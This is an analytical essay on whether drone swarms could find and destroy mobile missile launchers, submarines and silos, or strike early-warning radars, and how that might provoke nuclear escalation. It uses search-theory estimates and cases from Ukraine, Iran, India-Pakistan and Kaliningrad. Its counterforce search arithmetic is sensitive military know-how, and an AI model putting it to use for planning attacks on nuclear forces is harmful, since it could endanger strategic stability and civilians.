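Ukraine could easily find Russia's bombers because large aircraft on open airfields show up in satellite photographs. Mobile launchers and missile submarines survive by staying hidden. Russia and China rely on both for retaliation, and the United States relies on submarines. A swarm could therefore threaten a second strike only if it could find these forces or damage missile silos, whose positions are known.

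### From finding to destroying

An attacker has to find a possible launcher, confirm that it is real, and track it until a weapon arrives. The weapon then has to get through the defences and do enough damage to disable the launcher. The attacker must do this to almost every launcher at nearly the same time, because after the first strikes, the crews of the others will scatter or fire.

If the attacker succeeds at each of the five steps 95 per cent of the time, it destroys a given launcher only 77 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, it must succeed about 99 per cent of the time at every step.

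*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that second-strike forces survive largely because launchers and submarines are hard to find and track for long enough to hit. Drones could shorten the time between finding a launcher and hitting it. A ballistic missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away takes about 14 minutes to arrive, and in that time a launcher moving at 40 km/h can drive nine kilometres. A drone that carries both a camera and a warhead can attack as soon as it recognises the launcher. It doesn't need a large warhead, because the launcher has little armour and carries many tonnes of solid fuel.

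A large number of drones helps most with finding targets, since they can search many places at once. Coordination helps with timing, and with tracking, because a fresh drone can take over from one whose battery is low. Neither helps much with identification, because a thousand drones running the same software will probably make the same mistake about the same decoy. Small drones also have more difficulty than missiles in reaching the target, because they are slow and have a short range.

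### The arithmetic of a search

The standard model of a random search comes from Bernard Koopman, an American mathematician who worked on hunting submarines in the Second World War:

P = 1 − exp(−NwuT/A)

- **P** is the probability that at least one searcher finds the target.
- **N** is the number of searchers.
- **w** is the width of the strip that each searcher inspects as it moves.
- **u** is the searcher's speed.
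- **T** is the time spent searching.
- **A** is the area in which the target may be.

The product NwuT is the total ground that the searchers inspect, counting overlaps each time. If it equals the whole search area, the chance of success is only 63 per cent, because random paths cross and a moving target can move onto ground that a searcher has already passed. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a 95 per cent chance takes about three times as long as one complete sweep, and 99 per cent more than four times.

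Suppose a launcher left its base three hours ago and can drive at 40 km/h. It may be anywhere within 120 km of the base, an area of about 45,000 km², slightly larger than Denmark. Each drone inspects a strip 1 km wide at 100 km/h for two hours, so it covers 200 km². A hundred drones would have about a 36% chance of finding the launcher, and a thousand would have about a 99% chance.

Drones that divide the area among themselves do better than this. About 230 drones flying side by side would search every square kilometre once for a launcher parked in the open. But massed drones on preset parallel routes could do the same. A swarm has an advantage only when something goes wrong, for instance when defenders shoot down several drones and the others have to close the gap, or when a doubtful sighting needs a second look.

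### Roads, decoys and defences

The example is sensitive to its assumptions, and some changes help the attacker:

| Assumption | 100 drones | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| The launcher has had six hours to move, not three | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Each drone recognises the launcher on one pass in four | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Defenders shoot down half the drones at the start | 0.20 | 0.89 |
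| The launcher stays on a sparse road network | 0.93 | Over 0.99 |

Time matters a great deal, because the search area grows with the square of the distance the missile launcher has driven. Air defence matters less than one might expect against a large force, because a thousand drones that lose half their number still have a good chance of finding the launcher. This tolerance for losses is one of the main attractions of cheap weapons.

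The row on roads uses a figure from *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007), which put the density of standard roads in China at 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre. At that density, the search area would contain about 7,700 kilometres of road, and a hundred drones could fly along all of it more than twice. But China now has over five million kilometres of roads of all kinds, about three times Li's total. At this higher density, a hundred drones' chance of success falls to a little over half.

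No number of drones will find a launcher in a tunnel, and few will find one in a closed shed or under dense trees. Decoys and ordinary traffic would also cause false alarms. Suppose that 5,000 lorries are on the roads in the area and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a launcher. The drones would report fifty lorries as launchers, along with the real one. An attacker could hardly afford to fire long-range missiles at all of them, but it could strike them all with a thousand cheap drones if it were willing to kill fifty lorry drivers.

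Weather favours the defender, who can choose to move missiles when fog hides the road from cameras or when ice or strong wind keeps small drones on the ground.

Range is probably the hardest limit. A drone that flies for two hours at 100 km/h can travel 200 kilometres, including the journey to the search area. Many Russian and Chinese missile bases lie much further than that from any border or coast, so an aircraft, missile or lorry would have to carry the drones closer. At 1,000 drones per search area, an attacker would need 100,000 drones if an enemy's 100 launchers each hid in a separate area, or 10,000 if ten launchers shared each area. Ukraine took eighteen months to prepare its attack on Russian bombers, which used 117 drones.

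### Why near-success is not enough

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6 per cent. Raising the chance against each launcher to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying all of them to only 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about 99.9 per cent against each. Many modern missiles carry several warheads, so even five surviving launchers could destroy more than five cities.

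An attacker is much more likely to destroy all of a small force than all of a large one. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it has a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance against each launcher to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying all 20 to 82 per cent.

These figures hold only if each launcher's fate is independent of the others, which is unlikely. The same fog may hide ten launchers at once, and the same software flaw may spare every launcher with a certain kind of camouflage. Such shared causes make both total success and large failures more likely. An attacker that destroys 95 per cent of launchers on average might, in the extreme case, destroy all of them 19 times out of 20 and none the other time. It couldn't know beforehand which outcome it would get, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy.

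Strategists have long disagreed about how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes optimists who think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will stop most attackers, and pessimists who want retaliation to be certain because deterrence has to work against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. He adds that nearly all nuclear powers have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces, although China was the exception for many years.

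### Whether hiding is getting harder

In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missiles for weeks, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think such a hunt would go better now. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they point to better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors left near important sites, and computers that can sort the results quickly. Press has since added that drones circling outside enemy airspace provide continuous data instead of the snapshots satellites once gave, so analysts can learn how a missile unit behaves in peacetime.

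Rose Gottemoeller argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors everywhere and large-scale data analysis may expose even mobile missiles and submarines. The American strategist Paul Bracken wrote that drones and precision weapons were making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and better". He expects the effects to vary by country and to shape the major powers' nuclear modernisation, crises between secondary powers and conventional attacks on nuclear forces.

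According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves during the June 2025 war with Israel and only tens in the next ones, while Israel methodically destroyed mobile launchers and storage sites. Israeli officials said that agents inside Iran had used small drones against some of the launchers. But Israel's aircraft flew over western Iran almost unopposed, and a launcher gives away its position when it fires. Iran was still launching missiles on the day of the ceasefire, eleven days after the war began. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

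The main reply to those who doubt that mobile missiles and submarines can stay hidden appeared in a 2025 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Its editor, Glaser (2025), writes in *The end of MAD?* that the articles suggest American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". Damage limitation means destroying enough of an enemy's nuclear force to make its retaliation bearable. Research suggesting the opposite had prompted the project, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The End of MAD?* (2025), the programme of a later conference on the same papers. The articles also cover missile defence and command systems, so their conclusion does not depend only on whether launchers and submarines can stay hidden.

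Both camps agree that sensors are improving, but they disagree about how well defenders can respond. Bracken, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), treats the missile and the hunt for it as systems that evolve in response to each other. If he is right, the results of any one search model will soon be out of date. A defender that expects drone searches can buy decoys, dig more tunnels or move launchers more often, and most of these measures cost less than a search force of 100,000 drones.

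### China's launchers and the problem of saturation

China is the best-studied case. Li asked whether about twenty DF-31 missiles, which travel on ordinary roads, could survive an American nuclear attack. He first assumed that the United States knew where each launcher was when it fired its warheads, which would land 14 minutes later. The attacker could then use several warheads to cover the roads a launcher could reach in that time. Li found that two to four warheads per launcher would be enough if the launchers drove at 20 km/h, depending on the density of roads, and eight to sixteen at 40 km/h. At 90 km/h, which Li considered technically challenging, forty to eighty would be enough. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of one type on its submarines, enough to fire eighty at each of the twenty launchers.

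Li describes this as a failure to "saturate" the attack, meaning that too few launchers were moving over too little ground to use up the attacker's warheads. Mobility alone did not protect them, so they also had to hide.

Li's results were much better for China when he examined a planned American system of 21 radar satellites that would follow moving vehicles. A row of three-storey buildings beside the road would cut the radar's chance of seeing a launcher to less than one in four. Steep hills would have roughly the same effect, and an avenue of trees would hide the launcher almost completely. He recommended moving a few missiles occasionally in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, and then hiding them again.

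Drones could undo part of this protection, because a drone at 100 metres can look between buildings and along an avenue from below the treetops. Unlike a satellite, it would have to be deep inside China to do so. China could also see drones flying over its missile bases in peacetime and respond by doing little more than moving the launchers again.

Chinese military writers discussing drones use "saturation" in a different sense, to mean sending so many aircraft at once that the defenders run out of interceptors or attention. Most of the writing that foreign researchers have translated concerns attacks on ships and bases, above all American aircraft carriers near Taiwan, rather than on nuclear forces. Saturation works well against the defences of a carrier group or an air base, which an enemy can locate fairly easily, but it does not help find a launcher in a tunnel.

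In the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), Tong Zhao reports that some Chinese strategists agree with Western scholars that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike. Wu, a Chinese nuclear strategist, tested this idea in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) by modeling a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been and remained "far from assured".

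China nevertheless behaved for decades as if it had a working deterrent. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explained this as a strategy of "first strike uncertainty". China only had to prevent an enemy from being confident of complete success, though the uncertainty had to be high enough. By this standard, a swarm that gave an attacker a 37 per cent chance of destroying everything would still leave China with a deterrent, since no sane leader would accept a 63 per cent chance of losing a city. A government that wanted to be certain it could retaliate would find the same figure alarming.

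Li's model is out of date on the size of China's arsenal, which now has far more than twenty long-range missiles. China has also built more than 300 new silos. CSIS argues that this reliance on silos makes China's force more vulnerable to a disarming strike than its number of missiles suggests. But that warning is about accurate nuclear and heavy conventional weapons, not small drones.

### Why silos are poor targets for small drones

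An attacker doesn't have to search for a silo but does have to destroy it. Press's calculations assume a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. In 1985 two warheads from an American Minuteman missile had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying it. Better guidance has raised that to about 96 per cent. Lieber and Press estimate that the chance for a single submarine-launched warhead has risen from 9 per cent to about 90 per cent.

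These gains come from accuracy. A small drone can hit within a metre of its aim point, but it carries only a few kilograms of explosive, while the warheads in Press's Minuteman example explode with the force of 335,000 tonnes of TNT. A silo door is a slab of steel and concrete that can weigh around a hundred tonnes, and a few kilograms of explosive would only scar it. Repeated hits on the same point would help a little, but the attacker would need them at hundreds of silos, kilometres apart, before the defender decided to launch.

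Press expects conventional weapons to become more able to destroy hard targets as accuracy improves. He presumably means heavy weapons that can penetrate concrete. Drones might help such an attack indirectly, for example by showing which silos in a field hold missiles. They could also damage aerials, power lines and vehicles on the surface, which might delay a launch without destroying the missile.

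### Searching the sea

Submarines have more room to hide than mobile missiles. Stefanick estimates that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly patrol in bastions, areas near their own coasts that ships, aircraft and shore-based weapons protect. He estimates that each country's bastions cover very roughly three million square kilometres.

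His worked example uses crewed submarines as hunters. Five missile submarines patrol in separate regions of 600,000 km² each, and two American attack submarines search each region. Each hunter moves at 10 km/h and can hear its target up to ten kilometres away on either side. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, and the chance of finding all five in that time is only 77 per cent. The example heavily favours the hunters, since it assumes they know the five regions, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance.

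An attacker could search for submarines with thousands of underwater drones, each poor at the task, instead of a few excellent hunters. A drone that inspects a strip two kilometres wide at 3.7 km/h (two knots) covers about 178 km² a day, so covering a million square kilometres once a day would take about 5,600 drones. By the random-search formula, they would have a 0.63 probability of finding a given submarine in that area in a single day. Raising the probability to 0.95 would take about 17,000 drones. Sweeping ten million square kilometres of open ocean once a day would take about 56,000.

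The assumed strip is plausible for a quiet target. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Miyako and Okinawa, which estimated that a sonar array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at a range of one to six kilometres. A small drone could carry only a much shorter array, which would probably have a shorter range. Conditions also vary, and background noise in the deep South China Sea can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

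Cost alone would not rule out the smaller fleet. If each vehicle cost a million dollars, 5,600 would cost $5.6 billion, less than one new American missile submarine. The greater difficulty is tracking a submarine after detecting it. A submarine moving at 10 km/h can be anywhere in an area of 180,000 km² a day later, so detecting it once a day would not be enough for an attacker to target it.

### Power, communication and trailing

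A drone would have to follow a submarine to keep track of it. The quietest method is passive sonar, which picks up sound without emitting any. It gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the drone has to manoeuvre faster than the submarine to work out the submarine's position. Active sonar sends out pulses and measures their echoes, but the submarine can detect the pulses from much further away than the drone can detect the echoes.

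Small vehicles run out of energy quickly. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large American underwater drone with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres in about 29 hours at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 kilometres in about twelve days at 9.3 km/h. A missile submarine may stay out for two months or more. Diesel engines would extend the drone's range but are noisy. A small reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick thinks that a vehicle with a reactor and enough sound insulation would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

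Drones could instead take turns tracking the submarine, each handing over to the next. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so the drones would have to signal by sound. Stefanick assumes that they can signal over ten kilometres, which he considers generous because the signal would have to be loud. Since nobody knows where the submarine will go, a drone must always be waiting within range. A grid with that spacing over ten million square kilometres needs about 100,000 drones at sea, with many more in repair or in transit. Longer-lasting batteries would reduce the number of spares but not the number in the grid, which depends on how far the drones can signal. The signals might also warn the submarine.

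An attacker can avoid searching for submarines by waiting outside their port and trailing them when they leave. The United States did this in the Cold War, and Lieber and Press write that at times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. It could do this because its own submarines were much quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

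Waiting near a port also exposes the hunter. Defenders can check the water behind a departing submarine, which Cold War analysts called delousing, or lead a follower past sensors on the seabed. Stefanick describes the contest as two searches running at once. If the defenders' sensors are four times as likely as the hunter to make a detection in any given hour, they have a four in five chance of finding the hunter first. More sensors improve the defenders' odds, and sensors are much easier to place and recharge near home than off an enemy's coast.

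For this reason, he expects underwater drones to protect missile submarines sooner than they threaten them. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has a range of more than 1,400 kilometres. China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Both projects would make a bastion more dangerous for intruders, although an advertised range and an announced budget are weak evidence of how well they would work.

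Uncrewed surface boats avoid some of these limits because they can use diesel engines and satellite radio. But defenders can see them and, in a bastion, sink them, so the boats seem more useful for guarding a bastion than for entering one.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

Some analysts think new sensors will cumulatively make the oceans "transparent", meaning that submarines could no longer count on staying hidden. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, of the British think tank BASIC, has argued that cheap uncrewed vehicles, several kinds of sensor and faster data processing could together achieve what no single invention has. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, judged it likely, and from some perspectives very likely, that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s, and doubted that countermeasures would keep up.

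Jonathan Gates examined the threat from drones to Britain's submarines in the *RUSI Journal* in 2016 and was sceptical, largely because the ocean is so big and the sensors have a short range. In 2019, Owen Cote of MIT pointed out that the ocean was already fairly transparent to the United States in the Cold War, because Soviet submarines were loud and had to pass American listening arrays to reach the open sea. The United States has quieter submarines and allies near its rivals' routes to the open sea, and its rivals have neither advantage against it. On this view, some navies' submarines are easier to find than others'.

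Stefanick adds that combining many weak signals does not remove false alarms. A sensor sensitive enough to detect a deep, slow submarine will also react to whales, wrecks and currents. Software that joins detections into tracks can then produce many false tracks, and above a certain density of false alarms it fails altogether, however powerful the computer. Satellite radar can sometimes pick up the wake of a fast submarine near the surface, but the chance drops sharply for a slow, deep one. Satellite lasers can penetrate clear water but not cloud, which covers at least half of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

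The two sides are partly discussing different periods. Stefanick's forecast runs for about twenty years, to the mid-2040s, and the Australian one covers the decade after that. The Australian result also rests on expert judgements about technologies that hardly exist yet, so it is stronger evidence of specialists' fears than of how sensors will perform. Stefanick's calculations are easier to check, but his caution about autonomy may become outdated. AI software is improving quickly, and drones that can navigate around fishing nets and recognise decoys may arrive well before the mid-2040s. However, better software will not increase the energy a battery holds or the distance a quiet signal travels through water.

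The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make satellite surveillance and missile defence cheap enough for a nuclear first strike to become feasible. The essay relies on large constellations in space, not swarms of small drones. Its argument is a forecast about the cost of known technologies, and nobody has yet built a system that would test it.

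### The arsenals most at risk

SIPRI's Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer concluded in June 2025 that large and varied arsenals would probably remain fairly secure against AI-enabled conventional weapons, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, might become more vulnerable. The land example gives a rough idea of how much geography adds to this. The table shows the chance that the same 1,000 drones would find one launcher in the open, if it could be anywhere in the country:

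| Country | Approximate area (km²) | Chance of finding one launcher |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 120,000 | 0.81 |
| Pakistan | 800,000 | 0.22 |
| India | 3.3 million | 0.06 |
| China | 9.6 million | 0.02 |
| Russia | 17 million | 0.01 |

All these figures are too low for an attacker with good intelligence, because real launchers use only a small part of a country. They are too high if the attacker's drones cannot reach the interior.

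North Korea looks the most exposed. It is small, has few good roads, lies next to a technologically advanced enemy and has no proven missile submarine force. Its mountains and tunnels are its best protection. Pakistan is larger, but its north is less than 500 kilometres wide between the Indian and Afghan borders, so drones from India would have a much shorter flight than drones sent against central China. India is larger still and has a few missile submarines.

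China's territory protects its launchers well, but its submarines have to operate in shallow seas or leave through straits that the United States and Japan watch. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged the Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Later versions are probably quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* stresses the narrow waterways of South-East Asia, which would constrain even quieter submarines. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), Zhao warns that foreign forces could use uncrewed vehicles to track, trail and attack these submarines without nuclear weapons. Beijing would then have to decide how to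 respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces outside its own territory.

Britain has the fewest targets because it keeps its whole arsenal on four submarines, normally with one on patrol. An attacker that found that one and struck the others in port would disarm the country. France also relies on four submarines but has nuclear-armed aircraft as well. The safety of both countries' submarines depends on the size of the Atlantic and on leaving port without being followed. Russia has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and an attacker would have to defeat all three at once. The United States has no mobile launchers, but its submarines have the most ocean to hide in and are probably the quietest in the world.

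## Attacks on warning and command systems, and the pressure to fire first

A swarm could easily find a country's early-warning radars, which are as big as office blocks and cannot move, even if it could never find the country's missile submarines. Radio aerials, satellite ground stations and many command posts are almost as exposed. Damaging these sites would leave most of the country's nuclear weapons intact, but its leaders might no longer know whether a nuclear attack was on its way or whether their own orders would get through.

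Nuclear use could then follow without anyone having planned it. SIPRI calls escalation inadvertent if a government attacks without foreseeing that its enemy will escalate in response, and accidental if it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Neither has yet led to nuclear war. Horowitz and colleagues note that military accidents have often raised tensions between countries, but they know of no war that began by accident.

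### Radars and command posts with two jobs

Many warning and command systems are used in both nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and can alert missile defences to either. An enemy firing conventional missiles at an American base therefore has an ordinary military reason to blind the satellites. But Washington might think that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, because blinding them would help with that too.

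James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this danger "misinterpreted warning" in a 2018 article on entanglement, which SIPRI cites. He also describes a "damage-limitation window", the period when a country's sensors still work and it may be able to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, for instance with missile defences. A country that is losing its sensors may decide to escalate before the window closes.

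Small drones can reach equipment on the ground, though not satellites. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the smallest drones could carry only a few hundred grams each. That would still be enough to damage aerials, sensors and air intakes.

The best evidence comes from May 2024, when Ukrainian drones hit the early-warning station at Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite photographs later showed damage to one of its two radars. A few days later a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometres to attack another warning radar near Orsk, apparently with little effect. These were ordinary long-range drones, and nothing suggests that they coordinated.

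A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity. An American official said the radars had played no part in the war, and worried that Russia might think its deterrent against the United States was under attack. If two friendly governments could interpret the same attack so differently, Russia could plausibly have misinterpreted it too.

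Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This counts against Acton's theory, but less than it might seem, because Russia had other radars and Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to launch through the gap in coverage. An American drone attack on Armavir would have been different, because the United States has the missiles that the radar was built to detect. The case shows that a nuclear power can tolerate losing part of its early warning when the attacker has no nuclear weapons.

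### A raid mistaken for a first strike

American and Soviet warning systems both produced false alarms of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused one, and a training tape loaded by accident caused another. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw an apparent American missile launch on his screens and reported it as a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer stress that people had time to check, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

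A government would misread a drone raid in this way only if it could not explain what it saw and also felt unable to wait. Most drone raids leave enough time to wait. A propeller drone at 180 km/h takes more than three hours to travel 600 kilometres, in which time the defenders can see that no missiles have followed it.

Russia is also used to large drone raids. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) describes hundreds of Ukrainian drones in the air between the Black Sea and Moscow on a single night in November. After many such nights, a Russian officer is unlikely to conclude from the number of drones alone that a nuclear war is starting. In a confrontation with NATO, however, this familiarity could make a raid more alarming, because an attacker would have good reason to disguise a disarming strike as a routine raid.

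The risk also depends on how quickly the victim can fire. Russia and the United States can launch missiles within minutes of a warning. According to SIPRI, France has no such policy, and China and India usually store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime. In those countries a false alarm would probably be over before anyone was ready to act on it.

### Fear of losing weapons before using them

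Leaders who expect to lose their nuclear forces may be tempted to fire first. A simple calculation shows how frightened they would have to be. Let W be the damage their country would suffer if it waited and the enemy then attacked with nuclear weapons. Let F be the damage it would suffer if it fired first and the enemy retaliated with whatever survived. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack with nuclear weapons, firing first reduces the expected damage only if:

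p > F/W

If firing first would reduce the damage by a fifth, F/W is 0.8, and leaders would have to consider a nuclear attack more than 80 per cent likely to justify firing first. If it would halve the damage, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Against an enemy with many submarines at sea, firing first would achieve very little, so F/W would be close to 1.

A swarm attack could make the victim think a nuclear strike is more likely, because it might look like preparation for one. It could also put pressure on the victim to launch its own nuclear first strike quickly, because each launcher it loses leaves it less able to limit the damage by destroying the enemy's weapons. Altmann and Sauer think that an attacker might have little confidence that swarms could disarm its enemy, but that the mere possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

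The calculation leaves out limited nuclear use. A government losing a conventional war might explode a single nuclear weapon to shock its enemy into stopping, even with no hope of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Horowitz and colleagues expect that if automation gives one side a large conventional advantage, the other side may rely more on nuclear weapons.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says fear of sudden defeat might also lead countries to adopt launch on warning in peacetime, or to authorise officers in advance to fire nuclear weapons. Either policy would make later false alarms more dangerous. But he also points out that nuclear war plans already deal with conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional command systems are mixed,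 since a purely conventional attack could then put their nuclear forces at risk.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are neighbours with fairly small arsenals, so fear of losing weapons should be strong there. SIPRI points out that missiles arrive sooner over such short distances, which leaves less time to decide, but that radioactive fallout could also drift back over the country that fired them.

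On 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and said it had avoided military facilities. The next day it sent Harop drones, which circle over an area and dive onto a target, against Pakistani air-defence radars. Indian officers said the several hundred drones Pakistan sent that night were probably meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence.

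Both governments treated these attacks as conventional, but the fighting escalated. On 10 May Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Within hours there were reports that Pakistan had called a meeting of its nuclear command authority, although the defence minister denied that one had taken place. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

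Both sides showed considerable restraint. Neither army invaded, and neither side is known to have attacked nuclear weapons on purpose. India publicly denied hitting Kirana Hills, where some analysts think Pakistan stores warheads. A 1988 agreement forbids the two countries to attack each other's nuclear installations.

The drones seem to have given both governments a way to retaliate that was less serious than sending aircraft across the border. They may also have helped escalate the fighting, since India attacked air defences before air bases.

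### Fighting faster than leaders can follow

Altmann and Sauer imagine two countries in a severe crisis, each with autonomous swarms close to the other's. The control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other fires back, and a war begins before any leader hears of the incident.

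Altmann and Sauer draw their evidence from markets. In 2011 two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until they had priced an out-of-print biology textbook at $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 automated trading played an essential part in a sudden crash of American share prices. Nobody bought the book, and the stock exchange had automatic "circuit breakers" that suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer argue that warring states have no common authority that could halt their swarms in the same way. They also argue that nobody could test two hostile swarms against each other beforehand, because neither side would share its software.

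The scenario requires both countries to have such swarms and to let them return fire without permission. No two armies were in that position by late 2026. Militaries have gone furthest in Ukraine, where the Hudson Institute describes AI-aided battle networks that still include human command. Horowitz adds that militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike losing control of escalation, so both have reasons to avoid such software. This is less reassuring if each side fears that the other will automate first. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, admitted in 2016 that a rival more willing to delegate to machines might force the United States to reconsider its restraint.

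A swarm battle that ran out of control would probably destroy many drones and stop when their batteries died. It would lead to nuclear use only if it damaged something leaders valued much more than drones, such as a warning radar, or made them believe they were losing too quickly to wait.

SIPRI is more concerned about software that advises commanders. Officers may show automation bias, accepting the software's conclusions without checking them, especially when time is short. A program that mistook a raid for an attack on nuclear forces could do more harm than one that wrongly fired at another drone, because its false report could reach the president.

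### Drones that nobody admits to launching

A ballistic missile's path shows roughly where it came from, but a small drone is harder to trace because it can take off from a field, a lorry or a ship. This could lead to nuclear use if the victim acted on a guess, or if a third country or an armed group launched the drones to start a war between two others. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread to small states and perhaps to armed groups, which would add more suspects.

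A real case arose on the night of 21 November 2026 in Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania. *Drone alert sounds in Russian exclave after Putin's veiled nuclear threat* (Bickerton, 2026) reports unconfirmed claims that Ukrainian drones had struck the region for the first time in the war. Its governor said that a "suspicious object" had come from the direction of Lithuania. Lithuania's foreign minister replied that his country had never authorised attacks on Russia through its airspace. *Explosions reported near Russian Baltic Fleet base in Kaliningrad Oblast* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports unverified suggestions that the drones came from a vessel.

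*Russia tied its Kaliningrad drone scare to Lithuania* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Lithuania's crisis chief said no explosions had been confirmed, and that Vilnius said widely shared photographs of a fire came from Iran. By the next morning, Russian authorities had reported no damage or casualties.

Seven weeks earlier, Putin had made a threat about the region, which news agencies reported in different terms. Ullah's *Putin warns West that Russia is prepared to use ‘all weapons’* (2026) reported that Russia was prepared to use its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, if Kaliningrad came under attack. Reuters' *Putin Says Russia Will Consider Using Full Range of Weapons* (2026) reported only that he said Russia would consider doing so if the region was threatened. Associated Press' *'Playing a dangerous game'* (2026) tied the threat to a "direct attack on the Russian Federation". A Lithuanian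 official trying to judge the danger that night would have had to decide which version to believe.

A government has strong reasons to find out who attacked it before using nuclear weapons, and it can usually wait. Wreckage, radar tracks and intercepted messages would narrow the possibilities within days. A government that blamed the wrong country seems much more likely to retaliate with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones. Even a conventional attack could be serious if it hit a NATO member such as Lithuania.

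### Autonomy, speed or numbers

Researchers disagree about which feature of these weapons makes a crisis more dangerous. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* attributes the danger to autonomy itself, because a government that deploys such weapons introduces something beyond its immediate control. A RAND commentary (2020) also predicts that autonomous weapons will make confrontations between the United States and Russia less stable, but describes many forecasts about military AI as exaggerated.

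Altmann and Sauer emphasize speed most, because it leaves people unable to step in and correct a mistake. Their separate argument about deliberate attacks depends more on numbers. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, cost little and are hard to stop, which together give a government a strong incentive to strike first. They limit this argument to conflicts in which both sides have swarms.

Horowitz agrees that speed is dangerous, mainly because of how people react when they fear it. He thinks the outcome depends most on how confident a country is in its second strike. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to automate its warning systems or keep its missiles ready for immediate launch. SIPRI's researchers see dangers in weaker human judgement and in better counterforce weapons, which would be dangerous even if a person approved every shot.

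The events of 2024 and 2025 fit the arguments of Horowitz and SIPRI better. Ukraine damaged a warning radar with a few drones that did not coordinate with each other, and Pakistan's use of hundreds of drones caused no reported nuclear alarm. The choice of target seems to have mattered more than autonomy, speed or numbers. Altmann and Sauer may still be right about speed, but there will be no direct evidence until two countries station autonomous swarms near each other.

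### Whether swarms could calm a crisis

Drones may also make escalation less likely, because nobody dies when one is shot down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call off the strike if Iran had killed a crew.

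Altmann and Sauer report the argument that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation, but they doubt that armies would use them this way. A commander willing to lose fifty drones could order them to hold their fire until a person had checked what was happening, which crewed aircraft can't safely do.

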